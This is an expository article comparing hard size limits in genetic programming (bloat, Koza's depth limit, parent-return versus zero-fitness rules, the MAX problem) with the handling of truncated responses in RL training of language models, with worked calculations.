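# Hard size limits in genetic programming and truncated responses in language-model training

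## How the two kinds of search work and what a cap does in each

Genetic programming produces computer programs automatically. It generates a population of random programs, runs each one to measure how well it does a task, and breeds new programs from the better ones, generation after generation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models, mostly on mathematics and code. The model answers the same question several times, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. The two methods developed in separate research communities, but both generate candidates, score them, and shift towards whatever scored well. Users of both normally set a cap, which is a hard upper limit on the size of a candidate. The cap applies to the parts of a program in genetic programming and to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language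 model's response.

### Program trees, fitness and crossover

Most genetic programming systems store a program as a tree. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) uses the expression max(x + x, x + 3·y) as an example. The root of the tree is max, which has two branches, each leading to a plus sign. The left plus sign has x and x below it. The right one has x and a multiplication sign below it, and the multiplication sign has 3 and y below it. The variables and numbers at the ends of the branches are the leaves.

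The size of a tree is its number of nodes, here nine. Its depth is the number of steps from the root to the furthest leaf, here three. *The Effects of Size and Depth Limits on Tree Based Genetic Programming* (Crane and McPhee, 2006) uses the same definitions, so a single leaf has size 1 and depth 0, and a full tree of depth 2, in which every operation takes two arguments, has size 7. A full tree of this kind with depth d has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes. If each operation instead has at most one other operation as an argument, the same seven nodes reach depth 3, so a size limit and a depth limit rule out different programs.

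The system scores a program by running it on a set of test inputs and comparing its outputs with the desired ones. For example, if the target is x² + x + 1 between −1 and 1, a program's fitness can be its total error over that range, where lower is better. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents. In tournament selection, the most common scheme, the system draws a few programs at random and makes the best one a parent, regardless of how much better it is than the others.

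New programs come mostly from subtree crossover. The system picks a random node in a copy of one parent and replaces the branch starting there with a copy of a random branch from a second parent. Poli and colleagues illustrate this with the parents (x + y) + 3 and (y + 1) × (x / 2). Crossover replaces x + y in the first parent with x / 2 from the second, producing (x / 2) + 3, which has five nodes, as the first parent did. But the system picks the two branches independently, so a child can be larger than both parents. If it had replaced only the leaf 3 with the entire second parent, the child would be (x + y) + ((y + 1) × (x / 2)), which has eleven nodes, while the parents have five and seven. That child would exceed a size limit of ten nodes but not a depth limit of three.

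### Bloat

In the early 1990s researchers began to notice that the average program size in a run would stay roughly level for some generations and then climb fast, typically with no matching gain in fitness. Growth in program size without a significant gain in fitness is called bloat. Not all growth is bloat, since runs start from small random programs and some tasks need bigger ones.

Why bloat happens was still in dispute when Poli and colleagues reviewed the theories in 2008. One result constrains all of them. For crossover that treats the two parents symmetrically, the expected average size in the next generation is

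E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ · p(ℓ, t),

where the sum runs over all program sizes ℓ, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability of selecting a program of size ℓ from generation t. Crossover itself drops out, because on average it removes as much material as it inserts. So average size climbs only if selection picks longer programs more often than their share of the population would warrant. One explanation, which Poli helped to develop, is that crossover keeps turning out very small programs. These can hardly ever solve the task, so selection lands on the larger ones every time. The equation matters for caps too, since a failing score for oversized programs alters p(ℓ, t) directly.

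The most pressing practical reason to cap program size is probably computing time. Poli and colleagues estimate the computation an experiment needs as roughly the product of the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of test inputs. With 500 programs, 50 generations and 20 test inputs, an average of 50 nodes means 25 million node evaluations per run, and an average of 5,000 nodes means 2.5 billion. Crane and McPhee encountered this by accident. Their runs with a depth limit of 23 typically took about five minutes, but one took about eight hours because the population drifted towards very bushy trees, averaging about 50,000 nodes. The depth limit was in force throughout, so a depth limit can bound size very loosely. Large programs are also hard for a person to interpret, and they may generalise poorly to inputs outside the test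 set.

### Rollouts, checkers and the advantage

A language model writes one token at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a different response each time. Training uses this variation by sampling a group of responses, called rollouts, for each prompt, such as a competition problem with a known answer. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) samples eight rollouts per prompt, and *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, samples sixteen. A checker then compares the final answer in each rollout with the known one. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 in both papers, and any other answer gets 0 in *PAEC* and −1 in *DAPO*. The quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward.

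Both papers build on an algorithm with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. If only the first rollout in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by four, not three). The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0 produces the same advantages, because the formula cancels any shift or change of scale in the rewards. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing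 to training.

Generating responses is often the main bottleneck in training, according to *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual for its open-source training tool. *DAPO* adds that a few very long responses typically dominate generation time when the rest of the system has to wait for them. So trainers set a maximum generation length. The default in Hugging Face's tool is 256 tokens, while Yang and colleagues allow 3,072 and DAPO allows 20,480. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reproduces settings from DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, that allow 32,768.

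A response that reaches the maximum length stops there, possibly in mid-sentence. The final answer normally comes at the end, so the checker usually has nothing to compare, and if the rule is that anything but a match is wrong, the response counts as wrong. The same happens when researchers test a finished model. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains a model on its own correct sampled answers. Every response that hits a cap of 4,352 tokens counts as wrong. On the main test set, between 1.3% and 10.3% of the GRPO-trained models' responses hit the cap, depending on the training run. On a second set, of problems unlike the training data, 20% to 55% did, and the researchers declined to draw conclusions from those scores.

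### What can happen to a candidate over the cap

Besides choosing where to put the cap, researchers have to decide what to do with candidates that exceed it, and the two fields handle these candidates in partly different ways.

| Rule | What the system does | Genetic programming | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-return | Replaces the candidate with an unaltered copy of a parent | Yes, in many systems | No, a rollout has no parent |
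| Zero-score | Keeps the candidate but gives it the failing score | Yes | Yes, a common default |
| Redraw | Throws the candidate away and generates another | Yes | Not as a standard length rule |
| Masking | Leaves the candidate out of the training loss | No | Yes |
| Gradual penalty | Deducts more from the score as size grows, before any limit | Yes, as parsimony pressure | Yes, as a soft overlong penalty |

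Only the zero-score rule carries over to language-model training more or less intact. Returning a parent is the traditional choice in genetic programming, although Poli and colleagues warn that it tends to fill the population with programs close to the limit. They describe two ways to redraw, either trying the same parents again at new crossover points or selecting new parents. DAPO's "dynamic sampling" does something similar in language-model training. It discards any prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. A prompt whose sixteen rollouts all ran over the cap without an answer would presumably be discarded too, but because their scores were equal, not because of their length.

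Both fields use gradual penalties, but the penalties start at different lengths. Parsimony pressure replaces the fitness f(x) of a program x with f(x) − c·ℓ(x), where ℓ(x) is the program's size and c is a constant, so every node lowers the fitness. A soft overlong penalty applies only in a band just below the cap, where the deduction grows with length.

Masking a truncated response may not remove all its influence on training. *Video-o3* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about long videos over several turns, gives the formula A′ = M·A, where A is a rollout's advantage and M is 1 if the rollout stays within the limits on context length and number of turns, and 0 if it does not. Suppose again that two of four rollouts are correct, one is wrong, and the trainer cuts one off and scores it 0. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5,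 so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The zero-score rule therefore penalizes the truncated response as much as the wrong one. Masking changes only the last advantage, setting it to 0. But the truncated response still affects the mean, which in Video-o3 covers the whole group. If it were excluded from both the mean and the standard deviation, the three finished rollouts would get +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, a noticeably larger penalty for the wrong answer. Hugging Face's tool offers masking as an option that is off by default.

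### Finished near the cap, or cut off at it

If a histogram of response lengths has a tall bar next to the cap, the responses in that bar may have finished just under the cap, which would be a pile-up. Or the trainer may have cut them off, in which case the log records their length as the cap, however long they would have become.

The confusion hardly arises in genetic programming, because crossover builds the whole child before the system checks it against the limit. The size of an oversized program is therefore known (eleven nodes in the example above), and the system could even run the program to measure its quality. Every program just under the limit is also complete. For a truncated response, the cap gives only a lower bound on the full length, and it is unknown whether the answer would have been right. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

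Hugging Face's tool distinguishes finished responses from truncated ones by logging three figures: the average length of all responses, the average length of those that ended by themselves, and the truncation rate, which is the share that did not. If a model generates ten responses under a cap of 4,000 tokens, and seven finish at an average of 2,000 tokens while three hit the cap, the log shows 2,600 for all responses, 2,000 for the finished ones, and a truncation rate of 0.3. The first figure alone would not reveal the truncation, because ten finished responses could also average 2,600. The log does not show the average length the model would have produced without a cap, which is at least 2,600 tokens.

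To find out whether a truncated response would have reached a correct answer, researchers have to let it run on. *ESPO* (2026) includes such a measurement for a method that stops a response early once a running score meets a set condition. The model keeps writing past that point, but training uses only the text before it. The researchers can then record the full length and count how many correct answers a real cut would have prevented. However, the measurement uses up the computing time that stopping early was supposed to save.

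### Lengths and learning signal

Any capped search therefore raises two questions. The first is whether candidates moved well below the cap, gathered just beneath it, or kept running into it. The second is what happened to the learning signal, the differences in score that the search uses to decide which candidates to favour. If every rollout in a group hits the cap and scores 0, there are no differences to use. Genetic programming has a closely related problem. Poli and colleagues note that if too many programs crash when run and receive nearly the same very poor fitness, selection has trouble picking out good parents.

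*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on models that write code, varies the share of truncated responses that training masks. With more masking, responses grew faster and settled closer to the maximum length, presumably because training no longer penalized the overlong ones. Masking every truncated response also made performance peak early and then decline rapidly. Final performance was best when training masked only some of the truncated responses, and only those that were not incorrect and did not end in repetition (the last 128 tokens had to differ from the 128 before).

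## Returning a parent when a program is too large

John Koza, whose books of 1992 and 1994 did much to spread genetic programming, set the maximum depth of a program at 17. If crossover produced a deeper child, his system replaced it with an unaltered copy of one of the parents.

In a passage that Crane and McPhee quote from his 1994 book, Koza called a maximum depth of 17 "not a significant or relevant constraint on program size". He reasoned that the largest permissible program whose functions all take two arguments would contain 2^17 = 131,072 functions and terminals (the leaves of the tree). That figure fits a full tree with 17 levels, counting the root as the first. If depth is instead the number of steps down from the root, the limit allows 262,143 nodes. Both sizes are far larger than most problems need.

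But this argument concerns the largest tree that fits under the limit, and evolved programs seldom look like that tree. In *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers*, Langdon let programs grow with no limit on size or depth. He used four standard problems and three ways of creating the first population, with 50 runs of each combination. Under ordinary subtree crossover, the average depth rose by 0.5 to 2.2 levels per generation and was between 32 and 101 by generation 50. In one set of runs, where the task was to rediscover the formula x⁵ − 2x³ + x, the final programs averaged 752 nodes and a depth of 54. A full binary tree with a depth of only 9 has 1,023 nodes. The evolved programs were therefore very long and thin, and would have reached a depth limit of 17 with far fewer than 131,072 nodes.

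Langdon concluded that standard runs would reach the 17-level limit within a few generations, and certainly before the usual 50. Crane and McPhee found the same mismatch under the zero-score rule, where the largest of nearly 100 million programs bred with a depth limit of 17 had 341 nodes. So the limit affects ordinary runs, as does the system's response when a child exceeds it.

### The advantage of being nearly too large

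As Poli and colleagues warn, the parent-return rule tends to fill the population with programs close to the limit, which is usually the opposite of what the user wanted. This happens because parents whose children often exceed the limit are copied unaltered more often than parents whose children rarely do.

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not theirs, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take programs that are plain strings of instructions, with a limit of 100. Two parents have the same length m. The system cuts each one at a uniformly random point and joins the head of one to the tail of the other. If the head is a fraction u of its parent and the tail a fraction v of the other, the child has length (u + v)·m, and it breaks the limit when u + v is greater than 100/m. Plotted on a square with sides of 1, the pairs (u, v) that meet this condition fill a triangle in one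 corner, whose two equal sides measure 2 − 100/m. For m between 50 and 100 the chance of breaking the limit is therefore

P = (2 − 100/m)² / 2.

This chance is 0 for two parents of length m = 50, 5.6% at m = 60 and 39.5% at m = 90. Under the parent-return rule, it is also the chance that a crossover puts an exact copy of one parent into the next generation.

The benefit of copying a parent unchanged depends on how often crossover does damage. A copy has exactly its parent's fitness, while a recombined child is often worse than either parent. According to the replication accuracy theory, one of the older theories of bloat that Poli and colleagues review, a program succeeds in evolution if its offspring behave as it does, so the population drifts towards forms that survive crossover intact. An unaltered copy behaves exactly as its parent does, and the parent-return rule allocates these copies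 according to size.

Suppose one recombined child in five is as good as its parents, whatever its length. The table shows how many offspring per 100 crossovers are as good as their parents under the rule Koza used and two alternatives.

| Length of both parents | Chance that the child exceeds 100 | Parent-return | Zero-score | Retry with the same parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
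| 60 | 5.6% | 24 | 19 | 20 |
| 75 | 22.2% | 38 | 16 | 20 |
| 90 | 39.5% | 52 | 12 | 20 |
| 100 | 50% | 60 | 10 | 20 |

When a parent is returned in place of a program that is too large, programs of length 90 leave more than twice as many good offspring as programs of length 50, even though the longer programs are no better at the task.

That doesn't yet prove that the population gathers at the limit, because the limit also removes the longest children. The legal children of two parents of length 90 average only 66. If all offspring counted equally, including the copies would raise the average to about 76, so the copies slow the fall in length but don't reverse it. Copies have a larger effect when crossover is destructive. If one recombined child in five is as good as its parents, about three quarters of the good offspring are copies, and the good offspring average 84. A pile-up under this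 rule is therefore most plausible on problems where crossover usually does harm, or where something else is already pushing programs to grow.

Away from the size limit, the effect is weaker for trees than for strings, because most of the branches that crossover can pick are tiny. In a full binary tree of 127 nodes, 64 are leaves. If every node is equally likely to be the crossover point, two such trees under a size limit of 140 produce an oversized child in 8.5% of crossovers, compared with 40% for two strings equally close to their limit. In a population of trees, the parents copied in place of oversized children should therefore mainly be those very close to the limit.

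### Repairs

Poli and colleagues would fix the problem by never returning a parent. They suggest using either the zero-score rule or a redraw instead.

The table shows that these repairs have different effects. Zero fitness reverses the bias. Parents of length 90 lose two children in five to the limit and leave 12 good offspring, compared with 20 for parents of length 50. Trying again with the same parents removes this difference in numbers, because each pair continues until it produces a legal child. (Poli and colleagues suggest giving up on a pair after a set number of attempts, which would bring back some of the penalty.) If the system picks new parents instead, a long pair that fails loses its turn, so longer programs leave fewer offspring, much as they do with zero fitness.

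Another option is to make oversized children rare. Langdon's size-fair crossover picks the branch to remove from the first parent at random, as usual, and counts its nodes. The replacement can have at most twice as many nodes plus one, and the system weights the choice so that the replacement is, on average, the same size as the branch removed. In the runs on x⁵ − 2x³ + x, average depth grew by 0.2 levels per generation, compared with 1.2 under standard crossover, and the final programs averaged 116 nodes instead of 752. Size-fair crossover succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, and standard crossover in 39.

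Langdon reports no harm to performance overall, though individual results vary a lot. On one Boolean problem with eleven inputs, size-fair crossover raised the number of successful runs from 37 to 49 with one kind of initial population and lowered it from 36 to 18 with another. In any case, a depth limit of 17 would reject far fewer children with an average growth of ten levels over 50 generations.

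Poli and colleagues suggest setting the limit by estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200% as a safety margin. If the smallest solution has an estimated 40 nodes, the limit would be between 60 and 120. They admit that good limits are hard to guess, so some trial and error may be necessary.

### Bushy trees and stringy trees

According to Poli and colleagues, the kind of limit affects the shape of the programs as well as their size. Depth limits fill the population with very bushy programs, which are effectively full trees because most of their branches reach the maximum depth. Size limits produce stringy programs, nearly all of them close to the maximum size.

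Part of the reason is probably that a program at the maximum depth can only grow by filling in its shorter branches. A size limit doesn't restrict depth in this way, and Langdon's runs without limits suggest that unrestricted programs tend to become long and thin as they grow.

The parent-return rule should push in the same direction, based on a count of crossover points in two kinds of binary tree: full trees and the stringiest trees possible, in which every operation has at least one leaf as an argument. Each tree is crossed with another of the same shape, both are exactly at the limit, and crossover picks any node with equal probability. Under a depth limit of 6, 33% of crossovers between full trees break the limit, compared with 25% between stringy ones. Under a size limit of 127 nodes, the figures are 33% for full trees and 37% for stringy ones. Bushy programs are therefore returned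 unchanged more often under a depth limit, and stringy ones more often under a size limit. The differences are modest, but they apply in every generation.

This argument is about tendencies, and the available measurements are of limited help in testing it. Poli and colleagues call the two shapes well known but give no figures for them. They cite two experimental papers on the effects of limits, including Crane and McPhee's. Its runs gave programs over the limit zero fitness, so it can't show how returning parents affects a population. Trees in those runs became only slightly bushier under a depth limit, with one large exception, the eight-hour run. The pile-up of nearly full trees may therefore depend on the parent-return rule, the problem, or both.

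### The MAX problem

A limit can also stop the search from finding a better program. The standard demonstration is in *An Adverse Interaction between Crossover and Restricted Tree Depth in Genetic Programming* (Gathercole and Ross, 1996), which introduced the MAX problem. The task is to build a program of depth at most D that returns the largest possible number, using a given set of operations and a given constant.

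With addition and the constant 1, the best tree is a full tree of additions, which returns 2^D. With addition, multiplication and the constant 0.5, multiplication is a bad choice near the leaves, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 while 0.5 + 0.5 is 1. Multiplying two equal numbers gives more than adding them only if they are greater than 2. The best tree therefore has two layers of additions above the leaves, then a layer where either operation works (2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4), then multiplications up to the root. For D = 5 it returns 256.

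When crossover produced a child that was too deep, these experiments kept a child within the limit instead of returning a parent. Crossover swaps two branches and so yields two possible children. At least one is always within the limit, because the depths that the two swapped branches reach add up to the same total before and after the swap. Each run had 200 programs, used tournaments of six, had crossover as its only operator and always carried the best program over to the next generation. A run that had not found the best tree after 500 generations counted as a failure. There were 50 runs for each version of the problem at each depth, with depths between 3 and 8.

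For the versions with the constant 1, the difficulty was almost entirely the time needed. For the others, the share of failed runs rose steeply as the depth limit increased. One failure, at D = 5 with the constant 0.5, illustrates the trap. The best program was a full tree with a multiplication at the root and additions everywhere else. Each half returned 8, so the program returned 64, a quarter of the optimum. Changing the two additions just below the root to multiplications would have produced the perfect tree, and changing just one would have doubled the result to 128.

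Crossover could not make that change. It moves whole branches, so it can put a multiplication just below the root only by inserting a branch that begins with one. All the fit programs in the population had the same shape, and their only multiplication was at the root. The branch that begins at the root is the entire tree, of depth 5, and moving it one level down makes a tree of depth 6, which the limit forbids.

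Legal crossovers between copies of this tree can't improve it either. If the incoming branch is as tall as the one it replaces, the two are identical, so nothing changes. If it is shorter, it returns a smaller number, so the program gets worse. A population of such trees can therefore never improve without another operator.

The population gets into this state because selection removes most of the multiplications while programs are small, when additions improve fitness and multiplications don't. By the time multiplication becomes useful in the upper levels, the trees have filled up to the limit and those levels hardly change. In a full tree of depth 5, only 3 of the 63 nodes are in the top two levels, so about 95% of random crossover points are further down. Without a depth limit, crossover could still move a large branch with a multiplication at the top into a new position, but the limit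 prevents this and makes the early loss permanent.

Later runs added mutation, and the results fit this explanation. Crossover produced 60% of the new programs, changing a single node produced 20%, and replacing a branch with a random new one produced the other 20%. With the constant 0.5, every run then found the best tree at every depth tested, as expected if a stuck population lacks only a single multiplication sign. A version with multiplication, division and the constant 0.9 remained hard. Its best tree is lopsided, with divisions running down one side, and a stuck population lacks large, specific branches that random mutation is unlikely to produce.

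Runs with a limit on the number of nodes still had the difficulty and appeared to be substantially harder, even with gentler selection (tournaments of three) and up to 3,000 generations. *An Analysis of the MAX Problem in Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) confirmed the basic finding for depth limits, that crossover and a restriction on program size can together make a population settle too early on an inferior solution.

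The MAX problem is an extreme case by design, so this may not fully carry over to ordinary problems. Its best program has to use the entire size allowance, which leaves no safety margin, whereas Poli and colleagues recommend at least 50%. With room to spare, the blocked crossover in the example would be legal. But Langdon's growth figures suggest that programs soon use up whatever room they have, even on problems that small programs can solve, and a population of bloated programs at the limit has the same trouble moving large branches around.

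Any rule that keeps the deeper tree out of the population creates the same trap, because it blocks the same step. Returning parents would presumably make the trap harder to escape. In a population of full trees at the depth limit, a third of all crossovers would break the limit, and each of these would add another exact copy of the program the search is stuck on.

### Koza's rule in software libraries

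Both the limit of 17 and the practice of returning a parent have lasted. ECJ, a Java toolkit for evolutionary computation, has a depth limit that its notes describe as Koza-style, with a maximum of 17. According to the notes, a smaller limit often gives better results. This fits poorly with Koza's view that the limit hardly constrains anything, because lowering a limit that never takes effect makes no difference until it is low enough to take effect.

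DEAP-ER, a derivative of the widely used Python library DEAP, has a function called static_limit that wraps crossover or mutation. When the wrapped operation produces a program over the limit, the function replaces it with a randomly chosen parent. The user supplies both the maximum and the way to measure a program, so the function can limit either depth or size. The maximum of 17 is not built in, but it persists through examples. A script from DEAP's own collection, reproduced in Snyk's *How to use the deap.gp function in deap*, applies DEAP's version of the function to both crossover and mutation, each with a maximum height of 17.

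Mutation also copies parents when the rule is applied to it. A mutated program has only one parent, so whenever a mutation would make the program exceed the limit, that parent goes into the next generation unchanged.

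## Giving oversized programs zero fitness

Crane and McPhee gave any tree over the size limit a fitness of zero, so it could never become a parent, and they did not replace it with a copy of a parent. Their runs therefore show how a limit affects program sizes without the advantage that such copying gives to programs near the limit.

### A task in which size earns nothing

The task, called one-then-zeros, has no practical use. Every operation in a tree takes two arguments and is labelled 0 or 1, and every leaf is labelled 0. A tree scores 1 if its root is a 1 and every node below it is a 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Correct trees can have three or more nodes, and all of them are equally fit.

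Each population started with 1,000 correct trees, all full trees of seven nodes, so the runs did not need to find a solution. Crossover was the only operator, and every node, including the root, was equally likely to be the crossover point. Parents came at random from the trees that scored 1. Crane and McPhee tried ten depth limits between 5 and 50 and thirteen size limits between 50 and 15,000, with about 30 runs of 3,000 generations for each.

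They chose the task because it makes programs bloat, and a short calculation shows why it does. Crossover spoils a correct tree in two ways. It can insert the whole second parent somewhere below the first parent's root, which puts a second 1 into the tree. Or it can replace the whole first parent with a lower branch of the second, which leaves no 1 at all. The child is correct only if both crossover points are below the root or both are at the root. For parents with a and b nodes, the chance of this is

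P = (1 − 1/a)(1 − 1/b) + 1/(ab).

That comes to 76% for two parents of 7 nodes, 95% for two of 41 and 98% for two of 101. Larger parents produce more correct children, although their own fitness is no higher. Crane and McPhee also think accurate replication probably drives much of the bloat here, since it benefits large trees of any shape.

### Where the average settles

In every run, the average program size rose quickly in the early generations and then stayed near a level that depended on the size limit. Crane and McPhee call this level the convergent average size and measure it as the mean of the population's average size over the last 1,000 generations.

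With a depth limit of 17, which allows up to 262,143 nodes, average tree size converged to about 42 nodes. The largest tree, even counting those that scored 0 for being too deep, had 341 nodes, about 0.13% of what the limit allows. A binary tree needs at least 35 nodes to reach a depth of 17.

The equation for average size in the first section helps to explain why there is a stable level, and why it is so low. Under this equation, the expected average size in the next generation equals the average size of the selected parents. Here the parents are a random sample of the trees that score 1, so the average can hold steady only if those trees are as large on average as the trees that score 0.

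A tree scores 0 if it is spoiled or oversized. Spoiled trees come disproportionately from small parents, so removing them raises the average size, while removing oversized trees lowers it. When the trees are still small, hardly any are oversized, and the average climbs until the two effects cancel. A small number of oversized children is enough to stop the growth while most of the population is still far below the limit, because each one is so much larger than the average. If the average is 42 nodes and the size limit is 118, removing one tree of 119 nodes lowers the average nearly as much as removing two single leaves raises it.

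Size and depth limits worked in much the same way. A size limit of 118 produced about the same average as a depth limit of 17, and a size limit of 600 about the same as a depth limit of 50. Raising the depth limit from 17 to 50 multiplies the size of the largest permitted tree by 2^33, or more than eight billion, but the equivalent size limit rose only about fivefold. Crane and McPhee estimate that the equivalent size limit grows slightly more slowly than the square of the depth limit.

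As trees grew, their average depth rose with their average size along the same curve in all the runs. Size limits left the population on this curve, but depth limits pushed it slightly below, so trees with the same number of nodes were a little shallower and bushier.

### The run that grew to 50,000 nodes

The eight-hour run with a depth limit of 23 settled at an average of about 50,000 nodes, while every other run with that limit settled near 70. Some trees in the exceptional run had more than 3.7 million nodes, still within the 16.8 million the limit allows. Crane and McPhee first suspected a programming error but found that the run was valid. Bushy trees had taken over by chance in the early generations, which probably set off a feedback loop that kept enlarging the trees.

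This was the only such case in more than 300 runs, and one case is too few to estimate how often it happens. Besides taking more computing time, such a run can distort averages. If 29 runs settle at 70 nodes and one at 50,000, the mean of the 30 is about 1,730, which is far from the size of any of them. A size limit would have prevented this growth, which is the main reason Crane and McPhee tentatively recommend size limits over depth limits.

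### Strong and weak limits

The idea of a convergent average size comes from *On the Strength of Size Limits in Linear Genetic Programming* (McPhee, Jarvis and Crane, 2004), an earlier study of strings. A string is a tree in which every operation has a single argument, so a size limit and a depth limit are equivalent. The task was the string version of one-then-zeros. The study presumably used the same zero-score rule, since Crane and McPhee describe their work as extending it to trees.

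McPhee and colleagues found that average program length settled at a fairly stable value only under a strong limit; under a weak one, it appeared to wander at random within a bounded region. Crane and McPhee replaced this division with a scale, defining a limit's strength as the standard deviation of the population's average size after convergence. A lower standard deviation means a stronger limit. The average varied by no more than about 3 nodes with a depth limit of 8, but by as much as 200 with a depth limit of 50.

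McPhee and colleagues attribute the wandering to uneven sampling of the possible programs. This is plausible if a population contains many short programs and a few very long ones, because the average then depends heavily on the number of long ones. In Crane and McPhee's preliminary data, population size seemed to significantly affect both the strength of a limit and the level at which the average settled, which fits this explanation.

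The formula for P suggests another reason. The advantage of being large shrinks as trees grow. Going from 7 nodes to 41 raises the share of correct children by 19 percentage points, while going from 41 to 101 raises it by only 3. Under a generous limit, the population is mostly at sizes where there is little pressure to grow and few children are oversized, so little brings the average size back when it drifts.

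### The theory of holes

An average of 42 could in principle come from a mix of many trees at the limit and many tiny ones. Crane and McPhee checked for this by plotting the distributions of size and depth. Both resembled a gamma distribution, with many small trees and a long, thin tail of larger ones, but dipped at the limit. With a size limit of 118, the number of trees fell sharply around 118 nodes. The dips in depth under a depth limit were more pronounced than those in size under a size limit.

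Trees missing from one part of a distribution must appear in another, and the theory of holes predicts where. A hole is a range of sizes in which every program has fitness 0. Crane and McPhee credit the theory to McPhee and colleagues' study and to Poli and McPhee's *General Schema theory for genetic programming with subtree-swapping crossover* (2003).

The theory rests on schema theory, which calculates how common each kind of program will be in the next generation. A schema is a pattern that stands for a set of programs, such as all strings of length 12. For an infinite population the calculation is exact. The version for strings is in McPhee and Poli (2002), in *Using schema theory to explore interactions of multiple operators*, where crossover joins the front of one parent to the end of another. If only length matters, it comes down to

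share of children with length n = Σ p(j)·p(k)·c(n, j, k) / (j·k).

The sum runs over all pairs of parent lengths j and k, and p(j) is the probability of selecting a parent of length j. There are j·k ways to choose the two cutting points, and c(n, j, k) is the number of them that produce a child of length n.

The zero-score rule sets p(j) to 0 for every length j above the limit. Crossover still produces children above the limit, but none of them can reproduce. Programs just below the limit also become rarer. A child of that length needs a long front part and a long end part, which come mainly from long parents. With the longest parents gone, fewer such children are produced, which leaves fewer parents to produce more of them in the next generation. Since the shares of all lengths must add up to 100%, shorter programs become more common.

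The effect is strong even in a population that starts at the limit. Suppose that every string has length 100, that 100 is also the limit, and that all legal strings are equally fit. Treating length as continuous, the next three generations look like this:

| Generation | Children over the limit | Average length of legal children | Most common length | Frequency at the limit, compared with the most common length |
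|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 17% | 56 | 59 | 60% |
| 3 | 9% | 50 | 42 | 35% |

After three generations of crossover, the most common length is less than half the limit. Trees would move away from the limit more slowly because most of the branches they exchange are tiny. The average length in this example would also keep falling, since nothing pushes it up. In one-then-zeros, the higher failure rate of small parents pushes the average up.

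Crane and McPhee's distributions fit this account. With a depth limit of 17, there were fewer trees at the limit and clearly more with a depth of around 10. With a size limit of 600, there were slightly fewer trees at size 600 and slightly more very small trees than in the equivalent runs with a depth limit of 50. The agreement is only qualitative, because the schema analysis deals with strings and the distributions are for trees.

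Another reason to expect a sharp drop in trees is that more than a quarter of crossovers between binary trees swap one leaf for another, which leaves the size unchanged. These crossovers can produce a tree just under the limit from a parent of the same size, but they can't produce one just over the limit, because no parent is that large.

### The conflict with the *Field Guide*

Poli and colleagues cite both studies next to their claim that nearly all programs end up close to the maximum size under a size limit and effectively full under a depth limit. McPhee co-wrote all three works.

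The results for trees are hard to reconcile with this claim. Under a size limit of 118, the average tree used little more than a third of the nodes allowed, and the distribution of sizes dipped where the claim predicts a peak. Under a depth limit of 17, the average tree had 42 nodes, fewer than the 63 in a full binary tree of depth 5. Only the exceptional run had trees resembling the bushy ones that Poli and colleagues describe, and even its average size was about 0.3% of the maximum.

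One explanation is the rule for oversized programs. Crane and McPhee's system gave them zero fitness and never returned a parent in their place. In the example with strings of length 100, parent-return would make half of the first generation copies of length 100. In the second generation, 21% would be copies of that length if the system picks one of the two parents at random. The zero-score rule produces no such copies. But the spike at length 100 fades within a few generations even with parent-return, so parent-return alone probably doesn't explain a lasting crowd in a population where all legal programs are equally fit.

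The task probably matters as well. In one-then-zeros, crossover between two correct trees of 41 nodes spoils about one child in twenty, so an exact copy has little advantage over an ordinary child. Crane and McPhee point out that a branch can usually move to another place in the tree without affecting the score. In most genetic programming problems, such as finding a formula that fits data, the effect of a branch depends on its surroundings, and moving it often does harm. Copies then have a much larger advantage, and so does any program with protection from crossover, which size can provide. In some tasks, such as the MAX problem, larger programs can also score higher directly, and selection would then push the population towards the limit under any rule.

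Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of measure. In each run, average size climbs steeply and then levels off far below the limit for individual trees. This gap is visible only in the full distribution of sizes, so on a graph of the average, the population appears to have reached the limit. Crane and McPhee themselves write that it "hits" the limit when the average flattens. The result also depends on whether one counts nodes or levels. Under a depth limit of 17, many trees are more than halfway to the limit in depth, but the average tree has less than 0.02% of the permitted nodes. Still, neither measure puts nearly all programs close to the limit.

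The rule and the task together are the most likely explanation, but we can't tell from these experiments how much each contributes. Running one-then-zeros with parent-return, and then a harder problem with zero fitness, would separate their effects. For now, the two studies are good evidence that limits change the distribution of program sizes, and the results for trees are evidence that a limit doesn't always cause crowding.

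### What one-then-zeros leaves out

Since every population starts with correct programs and no correct program is better than another, the runs can't show whether a limit helps or hinders the search for good programs. They do show that the learning signal doesn't distinguish a tree that breaks the pattern from a correct tree that is one node too large, because both score 0 in selection.

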